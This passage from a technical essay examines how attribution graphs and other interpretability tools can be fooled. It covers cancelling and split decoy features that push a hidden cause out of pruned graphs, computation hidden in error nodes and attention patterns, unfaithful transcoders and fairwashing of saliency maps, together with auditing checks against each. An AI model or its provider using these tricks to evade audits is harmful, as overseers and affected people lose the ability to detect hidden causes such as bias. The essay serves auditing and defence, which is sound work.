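compared with 0.75 for "say DAG" and about 0.19 for "Group".

The walker can't revisit a node because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so the infinite series for $B$ is a finite sum. In *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method on a toy scale, a graph of 306 active nodes across eight layers had no paths of eight steps or more, so $A^8$ was exactly zero.

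The three influences in the example add up to 1.75, the average number of steps in a walk. An 80% threshold therefore means 80% of the walker's visits, and a long chain of features gets more visits than a short one with the same effect.

### Why link farms fail here

A link farm depends on the walker restarting at the farm's own pages, but the walker in an attribution graph always starts at the output and never restarts. If an attacker adds a thousand features that take input from a target node, the equivalent of a thousand boosting pages linking to it, and none of them affects the output, the walker never reaches them and they pass no influence back to the target. Adding a thousand features that feed into the target doesn't change its score either, because its influence depends only on what happens between it and the output.

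Because attribution graphs have no loops, node influence is already a kind of hitting-time score, and it is personalised because it always starts from the output. Under that score, an attacker gains nothing from Sybils as long as honest users never endorse them, but attribution graphs have no equivalent of honest users. The output is a sound place to start, since it is the thing that needs explaining, but its incoming edges depend on the model's weights and on the transcoder, and an attacker may control either. The equivalent in TrustRank would be a spammer writing all the links on a page that reviewers had approved.

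Effects inside a neural network can be positive or negative, so a large pair of opposite effects can cancel out, diluting every other input to a node without changing the node itself. PageRank has a milder version of this problem. Each link a page adds reduces the weight of its other links, but the new links take a real share of the surfers.

### Cancelling and splitting

Suppose an output of 4 has two inputs. H, a cause that somebody wants to hide, contributes 3, and G, a harmless cause, contributes 1. H has an influence of 0.75, and the pseudocode's rule keeps only H because adding G would take the running total past 80%.

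Adding two inputs of +6 and −6 leaves the output at 4 but raises the sum of absolute values from 4 to 16, so H's influence falls to 3/16, or 0.19. Each new input has an influence of 0.375. Together they account for 75% of the influence, and pruning stops there, so the graph shows only two inputs that cancel each other out.

Hanna and Ameisen's rule is slightly harder to attack. It keeps both H and G in the original graph, and it still keeps H after a ±6 pair is added, because the pair's 75% share of the influence is too small to push H out. A ±8 pair does remove H. In general, a pair of size $x$ leaves H with an influence of $3/(4 + 2x)$, which the attacker can make arbitrarily small by increasing $x$.

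Splitting requires no extra effects. If six features that contribute 0.5 each replace the original H, each has an influence of 0.125, so G now ranks first with 0.25, although the six together still have 0.75. A Sybil attack normally uses extra identities to gain weight, but here they make something important look minor.

| Inputs to the output | Influence of H | Influence of G | Kept by the pseudocode | Kept by Hanna and Ameisen's rule |
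|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 3, G = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | H | H and G |
| H = 3, G = 1, pair of ±6 | 0.19 | 0.06 | The pair | The pair and H |
| H = 3, G = 1, pair of ±8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | The pair | The pair |
| H in six parts, G = 1 | 0.125 each | 0.25 | G and four parts | G and five parts |
| H in six parts, G = 1, pair of ±6 | 0.03 each | 0.06 | The pair | The pair and G |

Splitting alone can't remove a cause as large as H. Under Hanna and Ameisen's rule, the discarded nodes hold at most 20% of the influence, so at least 55 of H's 75 percentage points must stay in the graph. A smaller cause can vanish completely. Suppose H contributes 4 and sixteen other features contribute 1 each. H ranks first, with a fifth of the influence. If H is split into five parts of 0.8, those parts rank lowest, and pruning removes them because the other sixteen features make up exactly the 80% it keeps. The last row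 of the table combines the two tricks. The pair brings H's share below a fifth, splitting removes the rest, and the graph produced by Hanna and Ameisen's rule contains the harmless cause and the decoys.

Long chains can do something similar, because pruning counts a contribution again at each feature it passes through. If G contributes 3 and H contributes 1, Hanna and Ameisen's rule keeps both. Suppose G instead acts through one intermediate feature that passes its effect along unchanged. G and the intermediate feature then each have an influence of 0.75, while H still has 0.25. The first two make up 86% of the total, so the rule drops H. Using a separate transcoder for each layer can create such chains. When Ameisen and colleagues did this on a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, they found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.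 A cross-layer transcoder collapsed it into features in the first layer.

On long prompts, dilution can work before pruning begins. Computing every edge takes a lot of computation, so the software can start from the output and trace the inputs of the most influential nodes first. Hanna and colleagues set a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. If decoys push H far enough down the queue, the software reaches the limit before it traces H's inputs.

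Changing how the score handles signs doesn't obviously solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In the ±6 example, this gives the +6 input an influence of 0.6 and H an influence of 0.3. The pseudocode's rule would then keep only the +6 input. The −6 input, which shows that the +6 input is a decoy, would be missing from the graph.

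Keeping the signs throughout would protect H in this example, but shares can become very large when inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of +5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, so their shares would be 50 and −49. Opposing effects are also normal in models, so an auditor can't treat large negative edges on their own as a sign of tampering. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball raise the score for "basketball" and lower the score for "football". *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also traces competition between outputs through inhibitory edges.

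### Checks that would expose the tricks

The most natural test is to switch off one node at a time and measure the change in the output. In the cancelling example, this test supports the misleading graph. Removing the +6 input takes the output from 4 to −2, and removing the −6 input takes it to 10, but removing H only takes it to 1. The result is similar for splitting, where removing any one part of H changes the output by 0.5 and removing G changes it by 1.

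Ameisen and colleagues validated the score by removing every feature separately on 20 prompts. Node influence predicted the effect on the output better than direct edge weights or the feature's activation did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of removing the earlier feature was 0.72. These results are encouraging for models that nobody has tampered with, but they offer no protection against a decoy pair, because each decoy has both high influence and a large effect when removed alone.

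Removing nodes *jointly* exposes both tricks. Removing the ±6 pair leaves the output at 4, while removing all six parts of H lowers it by 3. An auditor can start by removing everything that pruning discarded. In the untouched example, the pseudocode's graph contains only H, and removing the rest takes the output from 4 to 3. When the graph contains only the decoys, the same test takes the output to zero.

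Finding the right group to remove is harder in a real graph. With default pruning, a graph for another of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompts has 55 nodes, which makes 1,485 possible pairs and far too many larger groups to test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) automates the search in graphs whose nodes are components of the model's weights. Its method for choosing which components to keep also looks for the combinations of removals that do the most damage, and trains the selection to withstand them. Without this adversarial step, pruning gave unfaithful accounts of the network. The pruned networks often reached nearly 100% accuracy on the task, much better than the model they were supposed to explain. According to the paper, the same problem probably affects a large fraction of existing work on finding important subnetworks.

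An adversarial test would catch the omission of H. A graph that leaves out the decoys would also fail the test, since removing the −6 input alone changes the output by 6. To see that the decoys cancel out, an auditor has to put them in one group and add their signed effects. The usual way of forming supernodes makes this unlikely. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign, so they would put the two decoys in different groups. People also normally form the groups after pruning, when H has already been removed. For this check, the auditor would have to form the groups before pruning and allow opposite signs within a group.

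Splitting is easier to catch by grouping, because the parts have the same function. The formula for an edge between supernodes adds up the edges from all members of the source group, so H's six parts again have a combined weight of 3. Similar imbalances arise without an attacker. In the original acronym graph, the supernode that promotes a D in the first position has six features, while the one that promotes an A in the second position has one. A ranking of individual features would understate the D group's importance.

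In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the grouping by comparing what drives each feature and which outputs it affects. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, they found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that produces harmful advice, and they could steer the model with them. The method should group six identical copies of H together, but it would probably separate the decoys, which have opposite effects on the output. An attacker could also make H's parts harder to match by giving each somewhat different inputs.

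Some evidence from ordinary models suggests that scoring components separately misses the ones that work together. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* compares two ways of finding a circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effect of each component, discards a set of cooperating attention heads when it prunes heavily. The paper's hybrid method keeps those heads. It uses the fast estimates only to narrow down the candidates, then applies a slower, more faithful method.

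Graphs predict the effects of removing features imperfectly even without an attack, so a failed check doesn't prove there was one. When one feature was reduced in the toy model of *One Nonlinearity Left*, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was 0.997 in the next layer, but 0.483 six layers later. Most of the error came from other features crossing their activation thresholds, which a graph of linear effects can't represent. An auditor would have to compare the discrepancy with those from similar prompts or from an earlier version of the model.

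### Would a real transcoder contain cancelling features?

The examples assume that the decoys appear as separate nodes. Whether they would depends on who makes the transcoder.

If the model provider supplies it, both tricks are easy to carry out by editing the transcoder alone. To split H, the provider replaces it with six features that have the same encoder and one-sixth of its decoder each. To make a cancelling pair, the provider adds two features with the same encoder and with decoders $u$ and $-u$. Whenever they are active, with activation $a$, they add

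$$a u - a u = 0$$

to the transcoder's output. The reconstruction, the error nodes and the model's behaviour are all exactly as before. The average number of active features per token would rise from 88 to 90 in the 18-layer model's largest transcoder if the pair were always active, and by much less if it were active only on sensitive prompts. A check on reconstruction quality would find nothing. An auditor who has the transcoder's weights could search for duplicate encoders and opposite decoders, though the provider could make them less obvious by spreading the cancellation over several features.

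Splitting doesn't require such crude editing, because large transcoders split features on their own. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A provider could therefore encourage splitting by choosing a larger transcoder, which also tends to have lower reconstruction error.

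Cancelling features are less likely in a transcoder that the auditor trains. If two computations in the same MLP cancel at the same token, the MLP's output contains only their sum. The transcoder is trained to reproduce that output, so it doesn't need to represent the two computations separately, and the training penalty on active features makes it less likely to do so.

The provider would have to put the opposing effects in different layers. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 5 push the output up by 6 and layer 9 push it down by 6. A transcoder has to match each layer's MLP output separately, so it has to reproduce both effects. With one transcoder per layer, the two effects have to be separate features, so the decoy appears in the graph. A cross-layer transcoder could use a single feature that writes to both layers. That feature's edge to the output sums what it writes to all layers, which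 comes to zero, so the decoy would disappear from the graph. To prevent this, the provider could let different parts of the prompt trigger the two effects, but it would then have to make sure they always occur together, since either one alone would change the model's behaviour.

The penalty wouldn't do much to limit the size of the decoys. Ameisen and colleagues use one that levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it is only slightly higher for a strong pair than for a moderately strong one.

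An auditor could instead reuse a transcoder trained on the model before the provider altered it, which would save a good deal of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model takes roughly 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,844 hours. The old transcoder calculates its features from the residual stream entering each layer, so it does not capture changes to the MLP itself. The added effects in layers 5 and 9 would therefore appear mainly as two error nodes. They would still crowd out H, but a graph dominated by error nodes looks suspicious. A new transcoder trained on the altered model could represent the same decoys as ordinary features with plausible labels, so auditors have reason to compare the graphs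 from both.

Ordinary training can also produce inputs that nearly cancel. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer network with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder of 4,096 features. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from the token's position in the text, which would suggest that it tracks position. But position also affects the feature through attention, in the opposite direction. Across 271 stretches of text, the two inputs were nearly equal and opposite, with a slope of −0.993 between them. Their sum never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needs to activate.

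This is the closest real example of the cancelling trick, and nobody designed it. However, the model is tiny, and the opposing inputs are two routes that carry position information into a transcoder feature, not a pair of cancelling transcoder features. The example makes it plausible that trained networks contain large opposing inputs, but it doesn't show that a provider could create them on demand in a large model while keeping its outputs the same.

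A user who controls only the prompt can't add features, but they can add text that activates existing features with opposing effects. These effects don't need to cancel exactly, because a small change in the scores rarely changes which token scores highest. How much this could dilute the important nodes would depend on the model and the prompt.

### Computation that never gets a score

An attacker can also avoid the ranking problem by moving the computation somewhere the graph doesn't explain.

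A provider could hide a cause in the error nodes, because the backward walk stops there. Ameisen and colleagues report a *replacement score*, which is the probability that a walk ends at a token of the prompt instead of at an error node. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score is 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with one transcoder per layer. Even with the better tool, 39% of walks end at an error node. Hiding a cause there would lower the score, but in an ordinary graph the score is already low enough that a modest drop would be hard to notice. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes often prevent them from tracing the important circuits even in models that nobody has attacked. Comparing the error share on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning would be more informative than setting any fixed limit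 on it.

Attention patterns are a better hiding place because they don't affect the replacement score. The graph treats them as fixed, so a feature that acts only by changing where the model attends has no edges for that effect, and its influence is zero.

A dishonest provider could use this gap. For example, a model might read a loan application and copy either "approve" or "deny" from its instructions. If the applicant's ethnicity determines which word the model attends to, the graph for a denied applicant shows only that the answer came from the word "deny" in the prompt. The features for ethnicity don't appear, even though every edge in the graph is correct.

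The usual perturbation experiment would also miss this, because it keeps the attention patterns at their original values. Removing the ethnicity features would therefore leave the answer unchanged and seem to clear the model. The auditor would have to let the model recompute its attention after the removal. The method by Kamath and colleagues, which breaks attention scores down into pairs of features, could then help find which features had directed the model to "deny".

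## How graphs mislead when nobody is attacking

Graphs contain a good deal of error even when nobody has tampered with the model. Auditors need to know how much, because an attacker can hide any distortion that is no larger than the usual error. Some of the error comes from the transcoder, which can produce the right values through a different computation from the model's. The scores that researchers use to find and test circuits add more error.

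### Right outputs, wrong route

The uncorrected replacement model for the 18-layer model picks the original's next token only about half the time, even with the largest transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text may well be higher. The test is also demanding because the transcoder's reconstruction errors, which average only about 11.5%, compound from layer to layer.

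*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match rate for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from the tasks it studies. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so the two figures don't show which transcoder is better. A match rate measured on one kind of prompt is also weak evidence about a graph for another kind.

Correcting the replacement model's errors on one prompt guarantees that its output matches the original model's exactly, even if the transcoder always outputs zero. That failure would be easy to see because error nodes would dominate the graph. A transcoder that reconstructs the outputs well by a different mechanism is harder to detect because the error nodes stay small.

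Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, built a simple example. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, with 1s in the first three positions and 0s elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature for that input alone. The network has no such unit, but the penalty on active features makes one feature cheaper than three.

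Suppose the new feature's activation is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$ and it writes that amount to all three outputs. On the repeated input, it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first number drops to 0.5, the network returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph would therefore show every output depending on all three inputs, when each depends on just one.

Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where concepts share neurons.

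*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures the same quantity in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B. At one late layer, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 means a perfect match in direction. Features that closely copy a single neuron accounted for nearly all of that similarity. With only the other features, it was about 0.05.

Those other features also tend to change when researchers repeat the training. The same paper trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other, and these made up 14% of all feature activations. The criterion for a close match was strict, so some of the rest may have had looser counterparts. Even so, an auditor who trains a new transcoder on a suspect model should expect many nodes to change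 even if nobody has tampered with the model. To find out how many, the auditor would have to train two transcoders on the unaltered model and compare them. Weight-sparse models would not need a transcoder, because they have few enough connections to trace directly.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders have a more specific fault. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found that they can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. In a longer version on LessWrong, the researchers describe a network they built by hand to compute

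$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. Otherwise both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

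$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps to reach its answer.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the two layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoder recovered the real algorithm. Its second-layer feature took $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as input and was active only when the answer was true. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four detected the four input combinations that make the expression true, and the other four each detected a case where one XOR was false. Together, the eight features wrote the second layer's output directly. The resulting graph runs straight from the inputs to the answer, although the network needs its second-layer neuron to produce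 that answer.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the activation of a feature multiplied by the length of all its output weights strung together as one vector. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of four layers, that length is

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = 2.$$

Four separate features of strength 1 would have a total length of 4. The penalty also levels off for strong features, which lowers the single feature's penalty further. Some early features have to be active anyway to reproduce the early layers, so using them for later layers too adds little to the penalty.

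If this reasoning is right, cross-layer transcoders should do too much of their work in early layers. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. The researchers then compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. Nearly all the contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily through the model with per-layer transcoders.

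Per-layer and cross-layer graphs can give very different explanations of the same output. For example, Gemma 2 2B completes a list of verbs in the MIT software licence with "sell". According to the per-layer graph, the model combines features for words related to selling with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. In the cross-layer graph, most of the path leads directly from features for individual tokens, which suggests pure memorisation.

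The verb features seem to be general. They fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect with a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph. A reader using the two tools to predict how the model handles an unfamiliar licence would therefore arrive at opposite predictions.

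The case against cross-layer transcoders is much stronger in the hand-built network than in real models. Nobody knows the true algorithm in Gemma, and Lange and colleagues accept that the per-layer graph could be the one that shows intermediate steps the model doesn't take. They suggest penalizing each layer's output weights separately, which would remove the lower penalty on features that write to several layers. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers, so the lower penalty may not be the main cause.

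*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers some independent support, though its analysis is preliminary. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature resembles a real neuron, the less it uses its connections to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. Ameisen and colleagues also recognised the risk. In their Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other through several layers, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but some may be short because the transcoder has skipped real steps.

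### Circuits that change with the data

Many circuit studies don't use transcoders and instead look for the attention heads, MLPs and connections that matter for a whole task, averaged over many prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tests whether these circuits stay the same when the data changes slightly. It uses three small language models and three standard tasks, including Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a phrase like "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

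The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.80, which for two circuits with 100 connections each means about 89 shared connections. Drawing a new random sample from the same prompts, with repeats allowed, lowered the overlap to 0.56, or about 72 shared connections. The researchers tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

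The choice of method mattered even more. On the Greater-Than task, two settings of one method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The circuits shared only three connections, but their error rates were 20% and 19%. A provider could choose whichever circuit looked better, and an auditor would have no reason to object based on the error rates.

Low overlap doesn't prove that either circuit is wrong, because a model may have redundant routes and the overlap measure counts a trivial connection as much as a crucial one. But an auditor comparing circuits from before and after fine-tuning can't treat an overlap of 0.56 as a sign of tampering, since resampling alone can produce it. Certified circuits, which come with a proof of stability, are one response to this problem.

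The scores of individual connections are unstable too. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection on each prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, a faster method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Each attribution graph explains one prompt, so unstable averages don't affect it, but this variation is a reason not to generalise from a single graph.

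Attribution patching goes wrong because it assumes that the output changes in a straight line as a component changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect $\Delta$ of changing a component by $\delta$ as

$$\Delta = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder},$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the fast estimate and $H$ describes how the output curves. If the estimate is 2 and the curvature term is −2, the component that seemed important has almost no effect.

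Most of the curvature comes from the network downstream of the component, so looking at the component itself doesn't help. Correcting for local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang compute the downstream term with one extra backward pass. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that takes five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%. They also flag scores for correction when the downstream term is large relative to the estimate.

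The edges of an attribution graph are exact only for the frozen model. Because the real model is nonlinear, an edge may not accurately predict how the real model would respond to a change.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

To test a circuit, researchers usually remove everything outside it and check whether the model still behaves the same way. They must replace the removed signals with something, such as zeros, average values, or values from another prompt (resampling). Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that this choice matters. As Ameisen and colleagues summarise it, faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly unimportant details of the removal.

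Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often such a score picks the wrong circuit. They took circuits that earlier researchers had identified and swapped some of their parts, keeping each circuit the same size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. Then they used 100 other prompts to check how often each circuit gave the model's answer or, for Greater-Than, a valid year. The table shows how often the circuit with the better score did worse on the second test.

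| Task | Resampling | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, when the gaps were filled with zeros, the score was slightly worse than a coin toss at identifying the better of two circuits. When it favoured the worse circuit, that circuit gave a valid answer 26 percentage points less often than the other, on average. The second test always used resampling, which probably gives the resampling column an advantage. That column still contains errors, and they were more common among circuits found by automated methods. Across four such methods, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13% to 24% of pairs.

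Geng and colleagues also used ten small models built with known mechanisms. With resampling, an altered circuit that performed worse than the true one received a better score in fewer than 10% of comparisons for every model. With zeros, the rate reached 77% for one model. For another, the circuits that wrongly received better scores performed worse than the true one by an average of 61 percentage points.

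This probably happens because removing the rest of the network gives the remaining parts inputs they never normally receive. A circuit can score well because it works on those inputs rather than because the model uses it. When the researchers restored some of the normal signals in 100 persistent cases, the better circuit then scored higher in 96. An auditor who checks for decoys by removing everything that pruning discarded should therefore try several replacements for the removed parts and not let the provider choose them.

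Average scores can also hide failures on particular inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits matched the model worst. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary task prompts with each of 1,000 other prompts that supplied the replacement values, making a million pairs. They measured the gap between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's with KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

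The indirect-object circuit had an average divergence of 5.2 and a maximum of 14.6. In the worst case, the prompt was about Tiffany and Sean going to a house and Sean giving a basketball to someone. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". The docstring circuit, which is supposed to predict the next parameter in a description of a Python function, often copied "file" from the replacement prompt. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

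Pairing any two prompts is a harsher test than the ones researchers designed these circuits for. When the replacement prompt had the same place and object as the original, the indirect-object circuit's average divergence fell to 0.6, but its worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found these failures by sampling prompts from the original task, so a user trying to mislead an auditor might not need unusual wording.

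### Where the graphs hold up

The best evidence for attribution graphs comes from changing features in the original model. For example, in tests by Ameisen and colleagues, node influence predicted the effects of removing features better than simpler scores did. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect. They made each change over a short range of layers and kept the attention patterns fixed, so the result is weak evidence about effects that pass through attention.

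Tests of particular mechanisms mostly agreed with the graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 fit the pattern less well, giving 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6. These tests are coarse because the researchers usually changed several features together and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

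Some transcoder features also correspond to parts of a model that other researchers had found without transcoders. An earlier study had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds features that match these neurons in three open transcoders. Removing the contributions of those features reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

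The local replacement model's predictions become less reliable further from a perturbation, as in the toy model of *One Nonlinearity Left*. One layer after the perturbation, the shifts in the local replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and were worse for the size of the shift than for its direction. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine scores, so this test doesn't show that cross-layer transcoders are less faithful. The largest transcoders reconstructed the model's activations best but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the shifts.

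## Fairwashing: models and stand-ins that give a flattering explanation

The errors in the last section were accidents, but a company with something to hide can give a misleading explanation on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named the practice after its most obvious use, making an unfair model look fair. They were worried about a loophole in European data protection law, which requires companies to explain some automated decisions, such as refusing a loan, but doesn't say what counts as a valid explanation.

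A company can retrain its model so that a standard tool explains it wrongly, or it can keep the model unchanged and pick a flattering explanation. Researchers demonstrated both between 2019 and 2022, on image classifiers and on models that use tabular data to make decisions about people. Since then, researchers have mostly studied whether an auditor could detect either method, with mixed results.

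### Training a model to change its explanation

A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph, by its importance to the model's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Node influence in an attribution graph works similarly.

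Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned networks to change these maps. Their training objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F(w; w_0).$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}_C$, penalizes wrong answers, which keeps the network accurate. The second part, $\mathcal{L}_F$, penalizes the explanation map from the new weights $w$ for differing from what the attacker wants, sometimes using the map from the original weights $w_0$ as a reference. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts relative to accuracy.

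In one attack, researchers aimed for a map that always highlights the frame of the picture, wherever the object is. They tried it on three networks that sort photographs into a thousand classes, and checked 10,000 images they hadn't used in training.

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy after Grad-CAM attack | Grad-CAM maps fooled | Accuracy after LRP attack | LRP maps fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
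| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% | 71.8% | 87.5% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 73.0% | 83.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% | 72.5% | 26.6% |

A more ambitious attack swapped the explanations of two classes. On pictures containing both an elephant and a fire truck, the retrained VGG19's LRP map for "elephant" highlighted the truck, and its map for "fire truck" highlighted the elephant, in about 95% of cases. The same attack almost never succeeded on DenseNet121. Fooling one kind of map often fooled others, especially when the researchers had trained the model to fool LRP, so an auditor can't rely on a second method to catch the problem.

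The retrained network's new map would be correct if the network had really started using the frame. Heo and colleagues tested this possibility on a DenseNet121 that they had trained to hide its most important pixels from Grad-CAM. They distorted pixels in order of importance and measured how much the prediction suffered. Distorting them in the original map's order harmed the retrained network's predictions almost as much as the original network's, so both networks seemed to depend on the same parts of the picture. Using the retrained network's own map did less damage than distorting pixels in a random order, so that map was wrong.

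An auditor could run that last comparison, the pixel test, without the original network. Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator who lacks the original model and its training data can't detect a hidden bias. The pixel test wouldn't identify the bias, but it would show that the map was unreliable. Heo and colleagues also found that adding small random changes to the weights neither revealed nor undid the manipulation. Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of an image was harder to fool. To do so convincingly, they had to give up about 10% of VGG19's accuracy at placing the right answer among its top five guesses.

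Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, aimed the technique at fairness. Their models predicted things such as income or reoffending from a person's record, and the goal was to make a sensitive attribute, such as gender, look unimportant. They added the size of the gradient for that one attribute to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|,$$

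where $x_{ij}$ is the value of sensitive attribute $j$ for person $i$, and $\alpha$ was 3.

The attack worked on six explanation methods at once, including LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that alter the input and measure how the output changes. Before the attack on an income model, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important attributes for about 3,800 people in the training data, and afterwards for almost nobody. With LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29.

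The modified model still used gender. Models that Dimanov and colleagues trained with the sensitive attribute held constant were clearly less accurate than the modified ones. The gradient probably did not reveal this because gender takes only two values in the data. Suppose the records code women as 0 and men as 1. A model's output can be flat near 0 and 1 but rise steeply in between. The gradient is then close to zero for every real person, although changing 0 to 1 changes the output.

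Anyone who could compare the modified model with the original would notice this attack, because accuracy on new data fell by 2 to 6 percentage points and between 7% and 19% of individual predictions changed. The researchers also couldn't control how the attack affected fairness, and the modified models were sometimes more unfair than the originals and sometimes less.

Even an accurate explanation that gives gender no weight doesn't show that a model is fair, because the model can still use other information that reveals gender, such as whether a person's record lists them as a husband or a wife.

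### Why models have room to do this

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) uses geometry to explain why a network's gradients can change so much while its answers stay the same. Real data fill only a thin surface in the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, look like static, which a photo classifier never has to handle. Training determines the model's answers on the surface, and therefore how they change along it, but not how they change as an input moves off it. The gradient includes those directions too.

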